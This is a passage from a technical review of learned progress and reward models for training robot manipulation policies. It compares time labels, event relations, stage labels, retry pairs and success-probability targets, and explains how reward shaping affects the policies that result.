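On the same recordings, RoboReward-4B reached a τ of 0.50, RoboReward-8B 0.47, Robo-Dopamine 0.45 and TOPReward 0.13. Robo-Dopamine ran without the goal image it was designed to use. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data alone, so a large part of its lead over RoboReward comes from its bigger dataset.

The preference output chose the better of two attempts at the same task 82.5% of the time. RL-VLM-F, a method that uses a general vision-language model to compare the last frames, did so 55.5% of the time with GPT-5 mini.

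To detect failures during an attempt, the researchers looked for stretches in which progress fell. On seven tasks with a Franka robot arm, this method caught 77% of failures on average with Robometer but flagged 30% of successes. With RoboReward-4B, it caught 69% of failures and flagged 37% of successes. Robometer did worst on folding a towel, where it caught 54% of failures and flagged 44% of successes, little better than guessing.

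#### Policy learning

The ablation result also held for policy learning. On two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, policies learned fastest with the reward model whose training included failed attempts.

On a real arm, the researchers improved an existing policy for lifting a bowl out of a tall dish rack and putting it on the table. Robometer supplied both the reward and the success signal, so people only had to reset the scene. After about 40 minutes, the success rate had risen from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% using RoboReward-4B. False success signals during training help to explain the difference. RoboReward signaled success 51 times and was wrong 45 times, often because the robot had moved another object. All 18 of Robometer's success signals were correct.

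In a longer task, the robot had to put a toy ear of corn in a pot and then add the lid. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward, which often gave the maximum score when the corn landed near the pot. Each result is based on 20 trials. Luo and colleagues also trained policies against Robometer's score in *CriticHack*.

### Ranking moments within an attempt

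*Event2Reward* argues that an outcome label is too coarse for this purpose. A policy learns from changes in the score between nearby moments, but a failed attempt may contain useful progress and a successful one may contain setbacks. The method therefore uses visible events, such as a dropped object, to compare moments within the same attempt.

For each event, an annotator marks a reference frame and the interval to compare with it, without having to estimate a percentage. The training loss penalises scores that contradict the event. In the table, p is the score of a frame in the interval, a the score of the reference frame and r the score after a recovery. The notation [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

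| Event | In the cup task | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | The robot hovers at the shelf, then releases the cup | [abs(p − a) − 0.02]₊² |
| Loss and recovery | Rollout B | [p − min(a, r) + m]₊² |
| No further progress | Rollout D | [p − a]₊² |
| Loss without recovery | Rollout C | [p − a + 0.1]₊² |

The margin m is 0.1, or less when the reference scores are close to zero. Suppose the model gives rollout C a score of 0.6 at frame 60, just before the drop, and 0.9 at frame 90. The penalty is then (0.9 − 0.6 + 0.1)² = 0.16. The penalty is zero if the score at frame 90 is 0.5 or lower. ReSTEP's targets, by contrast, fall further the longer the annotated error lasts.

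Training still uses time labels, but only for successful attempts without such events. The model receives the instruction, the first image, the five most recent frames and, if available, a picture of the finished task. In the event data, the five frames usually span less than half a second, so they don't show how long the attempt has lasted.

The researchers started with about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592, including nearly 47,000 failures. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the events, a person annotated each recording without seeing the proposals, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. For the recordings from RoboArena, GPT-5.6 Sol and the annotator chose the same main event type 87.6% of the time.

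#### Outcomes, events and time labels compared

To compare types of supervision, the researchers trained several reward models from the same starting point and used each to train policies on four long simulated tasks, with five runs per task. Each policy received a reward for success plus the change in the model's score. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training and the rate at the end. "Losses detected" is the share of comparisons in which the score was lower after an unrecovered loss than before it, and "range" is the average difference between the highest and lowest scores in an attempt.

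| Supervision | Success during training | Success at the end | Losses detected | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned reward | 14.9% | 27.1% | – | – |
| Time labels | 19.6% | 46.1% | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Time labels and outcome preferences | 19.4% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 0.568 |
| Event relations | 8.3% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 0.002 |
| Time labels and event relations | 36.7% | 74.7% | 54.5% | 0.510 |

Adding outcome preferences to time labels made almost no difference to the policies. The model had learned the preferences well, since it picked the successful attempt in about 95% of new pairs. But it made those choices using an output separate from the progress score, and the policy learned from the progress score.

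Adding event relations nearly doubled the average success rate. The extra data alone does not explain the gain, because average success was 19.1% when the researchers kept the same mix of clips but switched off the relation loss.

The result seems to conflict with *Robometer*, in which preferences greatly improved the ranking of attempts. However, the preference version here used only pairs of a success and a failure, while Robometer's pairs also included other tasks and rewound clips, and rewinding had the largest effect. The measurements also differ, and a model can rank final scores correctly but still give poor guidance from one moment to the next.

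The 54.5% detection rate for losses is barely better than chance, since random scores would be lower after a loss about half the time, and it comes from only 46 attempts. Time labels alone do worse than chance because the score tends to keep rising. The policies may have benefited more from correct scores during stalls than from the detection of drops. The researchers trained each reward model only once, so the five runs don't show how much the result depends on that training.

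#### Forty simulated tasks and six real ones

The main experiment used the full model on four groups of ten simulated tasks from LIBERO. The researchers adapted both Event2Reward and Robometer to each group with the same 200 recordings, while Robo-Dopamine received one demonstration per task. The table gives the policies' success rates at the end of training.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long tasks |
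|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

Event2Reward did best in every group. In the Spatial and Goal groups, policies trained with Robometer ended up worse than those rewarded only for success, so a learned score can make a policy worse even when the score's designers have tested it on many failures.

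The tasks on real Franka arms included three insertion tasks (a plug, a memory module and a network cable) and three others (stacking bowls, pressing buttons in order and putting toy vegetables on a plate). After 30 minutes of training, average success on the insertion tasks was 60.0% with Event2Reward, 37.8% with Robometer and 23.3% with the success reward alone. On the other three tasks, the figures were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%, respectively. A person judged success in all these runs.

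The large annotated dataset's contribution is less clear. The researchers trained a version that skipped this dataset but still learned from events in the 200 recordings for the Object tasks. The full model's average success during training was 3.4 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −2.5 to 9.2), so the true effect could be zero. Labelling a few attempts at the target task may provide much of the benefit. For the real tasks, annotating five imperfect attempts took about a minute per task.

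### What a correct order leaves open

#### Pairs can teach duration

Suppose every success in a set of pairs lasts 60 frames and every failure runs to a time limit of 100. A model that scores every frame −0.1, regardless of what it shows, gives a success a total of −6 and a failure −10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the success is better with probability 0.98, so the loss is almost zero. A policy trained on this score would gain by ending its attempts as soon as possible, even by failing quickly. If the better attempts were the longer ones, a constant positive score would fit the rankings just as well, and the policy would gain by prolonging its attempts.

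Averaging the scores over frames removes this particular solution. Robometer gives every clip eight frames, also to keep the model from using length as a sign of quality. This hides the frame count, but duration can still show because the same movement looks faster when the sampled frames are further apart in time. Robometer's random start and end points should weaken this cue. A simple check is whether the length of an attempt alone predicts the better item in each pair. If it does, the pairs need rebalancing.

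#### The order does not fix the size of the score

A cup on the table, in the gripper and on the shelf could score 0, 0.5 and 1, or 0, 0.9 and 1, and the order would be the same. With the first set of scores, a policy rewarded for changes in the score would earn equal amounts for grasping the cup and for placing it on the shelf. With the second, it would earn nine times as much for the grasp as for the placement.

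The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the size of the score differences, but it doesn't determine the scale of the scores when the pairs are consistent. If the scores put every pair in the right order, doubling them all lowers the loss. In the example of rollouts A and C, doubling the scores raises the probability from 82% to 95%. The final scale then depends on when training stops and on any limits the engineers impose.

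On one failed attempt, Event2Reward's relation-only version put 15 of 16 comparisons in the right order, but its scores all lay between 0.0013 and 0.0036. The version that also used time labels got 14 right, with a much wider range of scores. A change of 0.002 is negligible beside a reward of 1 for success, which is consistent with the poor results of policies trained on the relation-only scores. The penalties probably caused the scores to collapse toward zero, because most of them push the scores of compared frames down and none pushes a reference score up.

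Time labels prevent this by requiring scores to run from near 0 to 1 in successful videos. But they also reintroduce the assumption that progress is even, so the resulting scale may still give a long alignment more credit than a quick grasp.

#### Unseen failures stay unranked

A pair constrains the scores of the items it contains and of others that the network represents similarly. Training on A and C teaches the model that a missing cup matters, but it may not help with a cup placed upside down. If the labels distinguish only success from failure, they also don't rank failures against each other. A policy that has never succeeded needs a reward that scores D, with the cup at the shelf, higher than C because D is closer to success.

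The Robometer researchers acknowledge that their model may misjudge rare failures unlike those in its training data, and that it can't detect a weak grasp until the object visibly slips. Even on familiar types of error, its performance depends on how closely the training pairs match the distinction it has to make. In its designers' test, Robometer chose the video that matched the instruction in 97.6% of pairs showing different tasks. It did far worse when Liu and colleagues changed only the object named in the instruction. The two tests measure different outputs, but unrelated tasks are also much easier to tell apart than a cup and a bowl that end up on the same shelf.

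## Replacing time labels with stages, corrections or chances of success

Robometer and Event2Reward learn from comparisons but still take the scale of their scores from time labels. Other researchers have changed the labels by dividing the task into stages, correcting each recording's time labels using other recordings, or replacing progress with the chance that the attempt will succeed.

Rollout B, the slip and regrasp, shows how these labels differ. Suppose the robot grasps the cup at frame 20 and drops it at frame 40. By frame 45 the cup is on the table and the robot has started back towards it. It grasps the cup again at frame 60 and has it on the shelf at frame 100.

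### Stages with fixed shares of the task

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SARM* that a fully flattened T-shirt can have a time label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, because flattening takes longer if the shirt lands crumpled.

SARM gives each stage a fixed share of the scale. Annotators mark where each stage starts and ends. The share α(k) is the fraction of a recording that stage k takes up, averaged over all recordings. If stage k runs from frame s to frame e, the label for frame t is

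y(t) = α(1) + … + α(k−1) + α(k)·(t − s)/(e − s).

In the larger of two shirt datasets, grabbing the shirt took 5% of the time on average, moving it to the centre of the table 5% and flattening it 25%. A flattened shirt therefore gets 0.35 in every recording, however long the flattening took.

Within a stage, the label still follows elapsed time. Suppose the cup task has two stages, grasping and placing, with shares of 0.3 and 0.7. In rollout B, placing runs from frame 20 to frame 100, so the label keeps rising during the slip, from 0.3 + 0.7 × 19/80 ≈ 0.47 at frame 39 to 0.52 at frame 45. The SARM protocol limits such errors by excluding recordings with serious mistakes or missing stages, so the model learns about lost progress mainly from rewound clips like those in ReWiND.

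Chen and colleagues tested SARM on 36 attempts by a robot to fold a shirt, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM's scores classified 35 attempts correctly, compared with 27 for ReWiND. When trained without rewound clips, SARM got 30 right, although its error on human demonstrations barely changed. On a shorter task, unloading dishes from a rack, SARM led ReWiND by only 30 to 28.

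The researchers also used the scores to weight actions when training a policy to copy demonstrations. The policy folded a crumpled shirt in 8 of 12 trials with SARM, 3 with ReWiND and none with ordinary copying.

#### Restarting a stage after a failure

*Grana* adds setbacks to the stage label. If a task has K subtasks, of which k are complete, and the robot has done a fraction p of the current one, the label is

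(k + p)/K.

Annotators mark the subtask boundaries and any periods when the robot works poorly or undoes its progress. During an attempt, p rises 20 times faster when the robot works normally than when it works poorly, such as when it holds a misaligned screw. If the robot drops the screw, p returns to 0, but the robot keeps its credit for completed subtasks.

In one example, a robot assembling a model airplane has completed six of nine subtasks. It spends 8.33 seconds on the seventh, inserting a screw, and then drops it. For this interrupted attempt, p rises to

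0.95 × 8.33/9 ≈ 0.88.

The 9 in this formula is the shortest time, in seconds, that a robot took to reach 95% of the subtask. The researchers chose 95% as the maximum because the latest failures in their trials came just before that point.

The whole-task label therefore rises from 6/9 to (6 + 0.88)/9 ≈ 0.76, then falls back to 6/9 ≈ 0.67 when the screw drops. It stays there for 19 seconds while the robot picks up a drill, brings it to the empty hole and puts it back. The label rises to 7/9 ≈ 0.78 only when the robot recovers the screw and inserts it.

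How far the label falls when the robot drops an object depends on how annotators divide the task. If putting the cup on the shelf is one subtask, rollout B's label falls to 0 at the slip. If grasping and placing are separate subtasks, the grasp still counts as complete and the label falls only to 0.5, even though the cup is back on the table. Grana assumes that completed subtasks stay complete, which suits a mounted wing better than a grasp. The screw example avoids this problem because picking up the screw is part of the insertion subtask.

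In a study of 100 recordings and 12 annotators, making Grana's marks took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 1.1 minutes for marking only subtask boundaries and 2.6 minutes for giving numerical progress scores.

To test the labels separately from their own model, the researchers trained one version of Robometer on its original labels and another on the new ones. They then paired well-executed and badly executed moments of the same subtask from different recordings. On the airplane task, Robometer scored the better moment higher in 83.8% of pairs with the new labels and 63.9% with the original ones. On the toy car assembly task, the figures were 87.0% and 76.0%. Each task had only 12 badly executed moments, but this is the most direct evidence that the labels help.

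Grana's model chooses the current subtask from a written list and then estimates progress within it. A wrong choice can move the score by a whole subtask or more. Before any training on the toy-car task, the model chose the correct subtask 69% of the time and had a root-mean-square error of 1.38 subtasks. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the subtask instead, with 87% accuracy, the error fell to 0.49. Training on 15 labelled recordings of the task raised the Grana model's accuracy to 95% and lowered its error to 0.39. The model's input can include frames from after the moment it scores, so it may be less accurate when scoring an attempt in progress.

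### Correcting time labels

A team can also repair time labels without dividing the task into stages. UR-VC, the method of Zhao and colleagues, needs no annotation. It looks for similar scenes in other recordings and averages their time labels:

1. Take a frame with time label g and compute its embedding.
2. In each other recording, consider only frames with time labels within 0.3 of g, and choose the most similar one.
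3. Discard the match if the cosine similarity is below 0.90.
4. Average the time labels of the remaining matches. If there are none, keep g.

Frame 45 of rollout B shows the cup on the table and the gripper nearby. If the matching frames in three other recordings have time labels of 0.16, 0.20 and 0.24, the corrected label is 0.20 instead of 0.45, so the labels now decrease when the cup slips.

The 0.3 limit prevents some corrections. If the robot dropped the cup later and it lay on the table at frame 85, the search would cover only labels of 0.55 and above. It would miss the correct matches, at about 0.20, so the corrected label would stay too high. The method also assumes that similar scenes represent similar progress, but this is false for tasks such as pressing a button several times.

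#### A repair that VOC cannot detect

Zhao and colleagues applied UR-VC to 150 recordings of a robot flattening and folding cloth. For 13.4% of frames, the corrected label fell by more than 0.02 over about the next 1.7 seconds, which can never happen with a time label. The corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with time.

The 0.3 limit partly explains this, since it keeps every corrected label fairly close to the original. Short reversals also have little effect on a correlation over a whole recording. Suppose a score puts 100 frames in the right order except for a run of 13, which it puts in reverse. Its rank correlation with time is

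1 − 6 × 728/(100 × 9,999) ≈ 0.996.

The repaired labels would therefore score slightly lower on VOC than the uncorrected ones. The score would be the same wherever the 13 frames occurred, so VOC cannot be used to tell a drop in the label that matches a slip from one caused by random error. The corrected label falls in the researchers' example of a robot losing its grip on a garment, but they had no true progress values for the other recordings, so some of the 13.4% may be false alarms.

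They also used the corrected labels to mark the best 20% of training frames for a policy. The policy flattened and folded garments in 142 of 180 trials, compared with 131 for a policy trained without such marks. The difference is about 6 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −3 to 15, so it could be due to chance. Eight of the 11 additional successes came from one of the six table surfaces. The experiment did not include a policy trained with marks from uncorrected time labels, so it is unclear how much the correction itself contributed.

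#### Learning from retries

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* uses retry-supervised value learning, which keeps t/T for most of a successful recording but replaces it around each retry. An annotator marks when the robot starts to correct a mistake. The model learns from preference pairs in which frames near the mark should score lower than frames up to 2.4 seconds before or after it. Like Event2Reward's event relations, the pairs specify the direction of a change but not its size.

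Annotating each recording took about 43 seconds. Three annotators' marks for the start of a correction differed by 0.19 seconds on average. The annotators agreed less closely on when the trouble began (0.51 seconds) and when the recovery ended (0.66 seconds), so the method uses neither time for training.

In rollout B, with the mark at frame 45, the model learns that frames 39 and 50 should both score higher than frame 45. At the five frames per second used in the study, it also learns that the score should fall steadily from frame 33, even though nothing went wrong until frame 40. Pairs that include frames far from the mark have less weight, which reduces this error without removing it.

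The researchers trained the model on 30 recordings of each of four real-robot tasks and tested it on another 20 of each. In the table, "before" is the share of retries for which the average score in the second before the mark was higher than the score at the mark, and "after" is the share for which the average in the second after the mark was higher.

| Model | VOC | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
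| TOPReward | 0.903 | 32.9% | 91.7% |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 8.6% | 82.8% |
| Numerical drops around retries | 0.994 | 48.6% | 74.2% |
| Retry pairs | 0.987 | 74.0% | 96.7% |

Robometer has a nearly perfect VOC but almost never scores the moment before a mistake higher than the start of the correction. TOPReward and Robometer were not trained on these retries, so comparing the last two rows is fairer. The models in those rows used the same retry marks, but one was trained on a numerical target with drops written into it and the other on pairs. The model trained on pairs learned much more reliably where the score should fall.

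When the researchers used the scores to weight the actions the robot learned to copy, average success over the four tasks was 80%, compared with 41% when all actions had equal weight. Using scores from a model trained on the number of steps left until success gave 63%.

Annotators did not mark failed corrections, collisions, objects that fell out of reach, or long mistakes such as grasping the wrong object. The preference pairs therefore show only successful retries, with no examples to keep the score from rising when the robot reaches for a cup again and knocks it away.

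### Predicting the chance of success

Success labels need only the final outcome of each attempt. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ViVa*, combine that outcome with elapsed time. For frame t of a T-frame attempt, the label is

G(t) = (T − t)/T if the attempt succeeds, and (T − t)/T + 1 if it fails.

Lower labels are better. At frame 50 of 100, a successful attempt has the label 0.5 and a failed attempt has 1.5. If two attempts are the same length, the failure's label is 1 higher than the success's at every frame.

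The labels record that an attempt failed but not when. Rollout B succeeds, so its label improves even during the slip, from 0.61 at frame 39 to 0.55 at frame 45. In a failed attempt of 100 frames, the label improves from 1.99 to 1.00, whatever the robot does. Its last frame has almost the same label as the first frame of a success (0.99).

#### Whether an early frame can reveal a failure

Rollout A, the clean success, and rollout C, in which the robot drops the cup at frame 60, may look identical at frame 30. Their labels are 0.70 and 1.70. If the two outcomes are equally common, the best prediction from that image is the average, 1.20. In general, the prediction with the lowest squared error is

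expected fraction of the attempt remaining + probability of failure.

A model can therefore respond to a drop even if no label marks it. If half of all attempts fail, the best prediction just before the drop is about 0.41 + 0.5 = 0.91. If every attempt with such a drop fails, the best prediction rises to 0.39 + 1 = 1.39 just after it. The model can learn this difference only if its training data contain enough drops.

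An early frame may contain real evidence that the robot will fail, such as a cup out of its reach, but it may also contain a misleading cue. ViVa trains on both demonstrations and policy rollouts, and a quarter to a third of the rollouts fail. If nearly all the demonstrations succeed, movement typical of the policy predicts failure even before anything goes wrong.

ViVa builds on a network trained to generate video, and it predicts the robot's future joint positions along with the value. Lv and colleagues compared it with a value model based on a vision-language network. At marked errors, ViVa's predicted value moved in the right direction 61% of the time in box packing and 78% in organising a paper roll, compared with 51% and 67% for the other model. In shirt folding the figures were 100% and 50%, but these may rest on very few errors, since every version tested scored exactly 0%, 50% or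 100%. Policies trained with ViVa succeeded 80% of the time on average over the three tasks, and those trained with the vision-language model 63%. These comparisons support the choice of network more than the choice of label.

#### A probability that depends on the policy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, remove elapsed time from the target. Their model, eVTA₀, estimates

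p(t) = P(success | observations up to frame t),

where the probability assumes that the policy that produced the attempt also continues it. At frame 45 of rollout B, with the cup on the table, the success probability is 0.9 if the policy recovers from nine out of ten such drops. It is 0 if the policy always carries on with an empty gripper, as in rollout C.

The final frame of each attempt has a training target of 1 for success or 0 for failure. For each earlier frame, the target is what a slowly updated copy of the model predicts for the next moment. This technique, called bootstrapping, passes information about the outcome back through the attempt one step at a time.

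Suppose a policy succeeds after 70% of drops, so the prediction for frame 45 approaches 0.70. If the policy drops the cup in a tenth of attempts and has a 95% chance of success in the others, the probability just before a possible drop is

0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93.

The slip therefore lowers rollout B's score from 0.93 to 0.70.

The probability of success now must equal the average probability one step later. A correct score therefore does not rise on average over all attempts, although it ends at 1 in the successful ones. If the policy always succeeds, the correct score is 1 in every frame, and its VOC is 0 by convention. VOC is therefore unsuitable for testing a success probability.

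The trained model only approximates this definition. It receives only a limited number of recent frames, so it may miss earlier events that affect the outcome. Wu and colleagues also give some failed attempts final targets above 0 to make better use of those attempts, so the scores may not be exact probabilities.

A fixed success score becomes outdated as the policy improves, because a drop that used to end in failure may become easy to correct. The researchers therefore retrain eVTA₀ on new rollouts during policy learning. On real robots, they report success rates 20% to 26% above those of the starting policies. In unfamiliar conditions, retraining the score gave gains of 15% to 20% over keeping it fixed.

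### Choosing a label for the task

The table shows the labels for rollout B and what people need to mark. The SARM row uses the two stages from the earlier example, and the Grana row treats the whole task as one subtask. The matches in the UR-VC row and the success rates in the success-probability row are invented.

| Label | Frame 39: cup in the air | Frame 45: cup on the table | Frame 70: cup in the air again | Frame 100: cup on the shelf | People mark |
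|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time label | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1 | Nothing |
| SARM | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 1 | Stage boundaries |
| Grana | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | Boundaries, poor work, setbacks and outcomes |
| UR-VC | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | About 1 | Nothing |
| Retry pairs | Higher than frame 45 | Low point | 0.70 | 1 | Start of each correction and final outcome |
| ViVa (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 | Final outcome |
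| Success probability | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 | Final outcome |

None of these studies compared stages, corrections and success probabilities using the same network and recordings, so the choice among them has to be based on how each label works and on results from separate experiments.

For short tasks, stage annotation may not be worth the effort, as SARM's small lead on dish unloading suggests. If the robot can make many attempts and something can reliably detect success, predicting the probability of success is a good choice because the model learns directly from failures. A team with only successful demonstrations can't estimate a failure rate from them, but it can try UR-VC without annotating anything.

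Stages are the better choice for long tasks, because the time spent on each part can vary widely and an outcome at the end of a five-minute attempt gives little information about which part went wrong. Grana's labels suit assembly, where finished parts usually stay in place. If later work can undo earlier work, annotators would need a rule for withdrawing credit from completed stages. ViVa's results show that outcome labels can also work on tasks lasting several minutes, but its training used hundreds of rollouts as well as demonstrations.

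If a task involves many retries, SARM's protocol may discard much of the useful data, and ViVa's labels keep improving during every fumble in a successful attempt. Retry pairs are an easy way to teach the model where the score should fall, while Grana's labels also show how far it should fall. With either method, training still requires failed attempts so that the model learns which retries don't work. A model that predicts the probability of success learns this from outcomes, but it barely penalises a slip if the policy nearly always recovers. That is acceptable when only the final result matters, but not when any drop could break the object.

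## Training a policy on the learned score

Tests on recordings show how a score ranks attempts that a robot has already made. Training a policy on the score changes which attempts the robot makes, because the learning algorithm reinforces whatever earned the most reward. A rare kind of failure can therefore become common if it scores too highly. The harm depends partly on how engineers turn the score into a reward.

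### Paying for the level or for the change

At each step, engineers can reward the policy with the current progress score, called a level reward, or with the change in that score since the previous step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the same two options for a walking robot.

Rollout D shows why the choice matters. Suppose the state-based score rises linearly to 0.8 by frame 60, and the robot then hovers at the shelf until frame 100. In another attempt, identical up to frame 60, the robot then releases the cup and the score reaches 1 at frame 70. The table gives each attempt's undiscounted total reward.

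| Attempt | Levels | Differences | Levels minus 1 per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers until frame 100 | 56.4 | 0.8 | −43.6 |
| Finishes at frame 70, and the episode ends | 33.5 | 1.0 | −36.5 |
| Finishes at frame 70, and the episode runs to frame 100 | 63.5 | 1.0 | −36.5 |

If success ends the episode, a level reward gives a much higher total for hovering than for finishing, even though the score is accurate, because each extra frame at the shelf adds another 0.8 and finishing ends the accumulation. A success bonus would have to exceed 22.9 for finishing to give the higher total.

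Subtracting a point per frame solves this problem, because every frame before completion then carries a penalty. Robometer does this in its recipe for learning on a robot. The policy receives the predicted progress minus one point at each step, and the penalty stops when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. The reward therefore depends on the success prediction, since a false prediction of success also ends the penalty. Luo and colleagues checked the rule on 4,464 simulated attempts to open a drawer. It fired on 73% of successes and 89% of attempts that opened the wrong drawer, and on average it fired earlier for the wrong drawer (step 236 of 300) than for successes (step 295).

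When the reward is the change in score, the total is the final score minus the first, so hovering earns 0.8 and finishing earns 1.0, whether or not the episode continues. This works only if the policy also loses reward when the score falls. If engineers rewarded rises and ignored falls, rollout B, the slip and regrasp, would earn 0.4 before the slip and 1.0 after it. That total of 1.4 is more than the 1.0 for a clean success, so the policy could increase its reward by dropping the cup. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) cites a bicycle-riding experiment as a case where extra rewards gave the learner an incentive to repeat the same cycle.

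Neither form of reward corrects a score that tracks only elapsed time. Under the time-only baseline, the score rises by 0.01 at every step of a 100-frame episode. Difference rewards therefore give every such rollout the same total, so training doesn't favor A, the clean success, over C, the drop followed by the usual motion. If success ends the episode at frame 70, the total is only 0.7, so training favors stalling over finishing. Level rewards have the same effect, with totals of 50.5 for the full 100 frames and 24.9 for 70.

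### Adding progress to a reward for success

A progress score is safer as a supplement to a reward for verified success. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a supplement reward shaping. It uses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and a progress score can serve as Φ. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F does not change which policy is optimal, whatever Φ is. They also traced some well-known faults in reward shaping to extra rewards that lack this form.

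The proof rests on cancellation. Over an endless episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to

Σ γ^j [γΦ(s(j+1)) − Φ(s(j))] = −Φ(s(0)), with j running from 0 upwards.

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on where the episode started. It therefore shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged.

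No later step cancels the last potential when an episode ends, so engineers set it to 0, which subtracts the robot's accumulated progress reward. Suppose success earns 1, γ is 1 and Φ is the motion-only score. In rollout C, the robot earns 1 for going through the routine, loses 1 at the end and gets nothing for success, for a total of 0. In rollout A, the shaping also cancels, but the success reward remains, so the total is 1. The total reward therefore still favors A, even though the score is wrong about C. If the last potential were not set to 0, a high final score could outweigh a small success reward.

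Leaving γ out of F adds a small reward for the level of the score, because the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals F plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). With γ = 0.99, each frame spent at a score of 0.8 earns about 0.008 more than it would under F. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, unless engineers know more about the problem, any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a term of the form F can make a worse policy optimal.

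#### Potentials that change with time

Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to potentials that change during learning. The extra reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the robot reached the two states. The same terms cancel, provided that each potential keeps the value it had when the robot got there. The extension covers a score that rises with the clock, and also a reward model that engineers retrain while the policy learns.

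Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a simulated maze where the shortest route took 41 steps. The agent lost 1 point per step and gained 100 at the exit. In one condition, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the exit, which encouraged the agent to move away from it. The agent took longer to learn with either potential than without one, but it still found the 41-step route.

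The theorem's guarantee concerns the best policy, which an algorithm may reach only after a lot of practice. Robot experiments often stop after less than an hour, so slow learning can look like failure. The theorem is therefore consistent with results like those in *Event2Reward*, where adding Robometer's score to the success reward lowered final success on some tasks.

The guarantee also doesn't help when progress is the only reward, because shaping that subtracts the final score at the end of an episode then gives every policy the same value. Engineers who rely on the learned score therefore leave out the subtraction, and the policy learns to maximise the final score. If that score tracks the arm's movement, A and C score equally well.

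#### Progress, verified outcomes and the risk of failure

*FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combines a shaped progress reward with independent checks of success. The policy gains a fixed amount for a verified success and loses the same amount for a failure. Its reward also includes changes in the progress potential, with the final potential set to zero, and penalties for elapsed time and for the estimated risk that its next actions will lead to failure.

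The risk term addresses cases where apparent progress is misleading. Pushing a misaligned connector towards its socket looks like progress but may jam it, while pulling back to realign it looks like a setback. The risk estimate uses both the images so far and the actions the policy is about to take.

The starting policy succeeded 34% of the time on two real tasks, inserting a peg and stacking cups. After 300 practice attempts on each task, average success was 92% with the full reward, 85% without the risk penalty, and 83% with Robometer's guidance. The researchers kept updating their model on the policy's own attempts. When they instead froze it after its first adaptation to the task, average success fell to 86%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these gaps could be due to chance. The time and risk penalties are meant to change the objective, so Tan and colleagues do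 not claim that the best policy stays the same.

### PROGRESSOR: lowering the score on the policy's own attempts

Early in training, a policy produces scenes that no expert video contains, and a score trained only on expert videos can be far too high for those scenes. *PROGRESSOR*, by Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, counters this by lowering the score on the policy's attempts as the policy learns.

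Their model compares three frames of a video: a starting frame i, a current frame j and a goal frame g. Its label is a time label for the stretch between the start and the goal,

(j − i)/(g − i).

The model predicts a normal distribution with mean μ instead of a single number. The reward is μ minus 0.4 times the distribution's entropy, so uncertain predictions get a lower reward. A moving camera or a repeated movement can make a frame hard to place in time, and a wide distribution represents that uncertainty.

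During policy learning, the researchers keep training the model on expert videos with the labels above. They also train it on frames from the policy's attempts, using a method they call push-back, which moves the model's current prediction μ towards 0.9μ.

In a simplified calculation, repeated push-back lowers a scene's score to about 91% of its expert label if the scene appears equally often in expert videos and in the policy's attempts. Suppose the label is y and the scene contributes an ordinary squared error in both cases. The prediction μ settles where the upward pull from the expert videos, y − μ, equals the downward pull from the policy's attempts, 0.1μ, which gives μ = y/1.1. A scene that appears only in the policy's attempts has no upward pull, so its score shrinks towards 0.

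Push-back should help with rollout C. The open gripper above an empty shelf appears in the policy's attempts but not in expert videos, so repeated push-back would lower that scene's score if the network can see that the cup is missing. But push-back has the same weakness as Rank2Reward's classifier, because both label a scene by who produced it. If every expert approached the shelf from the right, a robot that correctly places the cup from the left would also lose reward.

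#### Simulated and real robots

The researchers trained policies on six simulated Meta-World tasks, using 100 expert videos per task and no reward from the simulator. PROGRESSOR did better than five other methods on most tasks. It overtook them within the first tenth of the 1.5 million practice steps when the task was opening a drawer or hammering. Push-back helped most on hammering and opening a door, but the version without it still beat the other methods on opening a drawer and a simple reaching task.

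On the reaching task, success peaked early and the return then declined. The decline was smaller without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back was penalising attempts that already looked like the expert's. The simplified calculation is consistent with this, because push-back lowers the score of even a perfect copy of the expert by 9%. They suggest varying the factor of 0.9 during training. A team that can verify success could also leave successful attempts out of the push-back data.

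The real-robot experiment tested PROGRESSOR's score without push-back. The researchers trained the model on videos of people in kitchens, froze it and used its score to weight the actions that a robot arm learned to copy. Each of four tasks had 20 successful demonstrations and 20 failures, such as reaching for a drawer and missing the handle by a few centimetres. Policies trained with PROGRESSOR had a higher average success rate than those trained with GVL, R3M or VIP, especially on opening a drawer and pushing a block.

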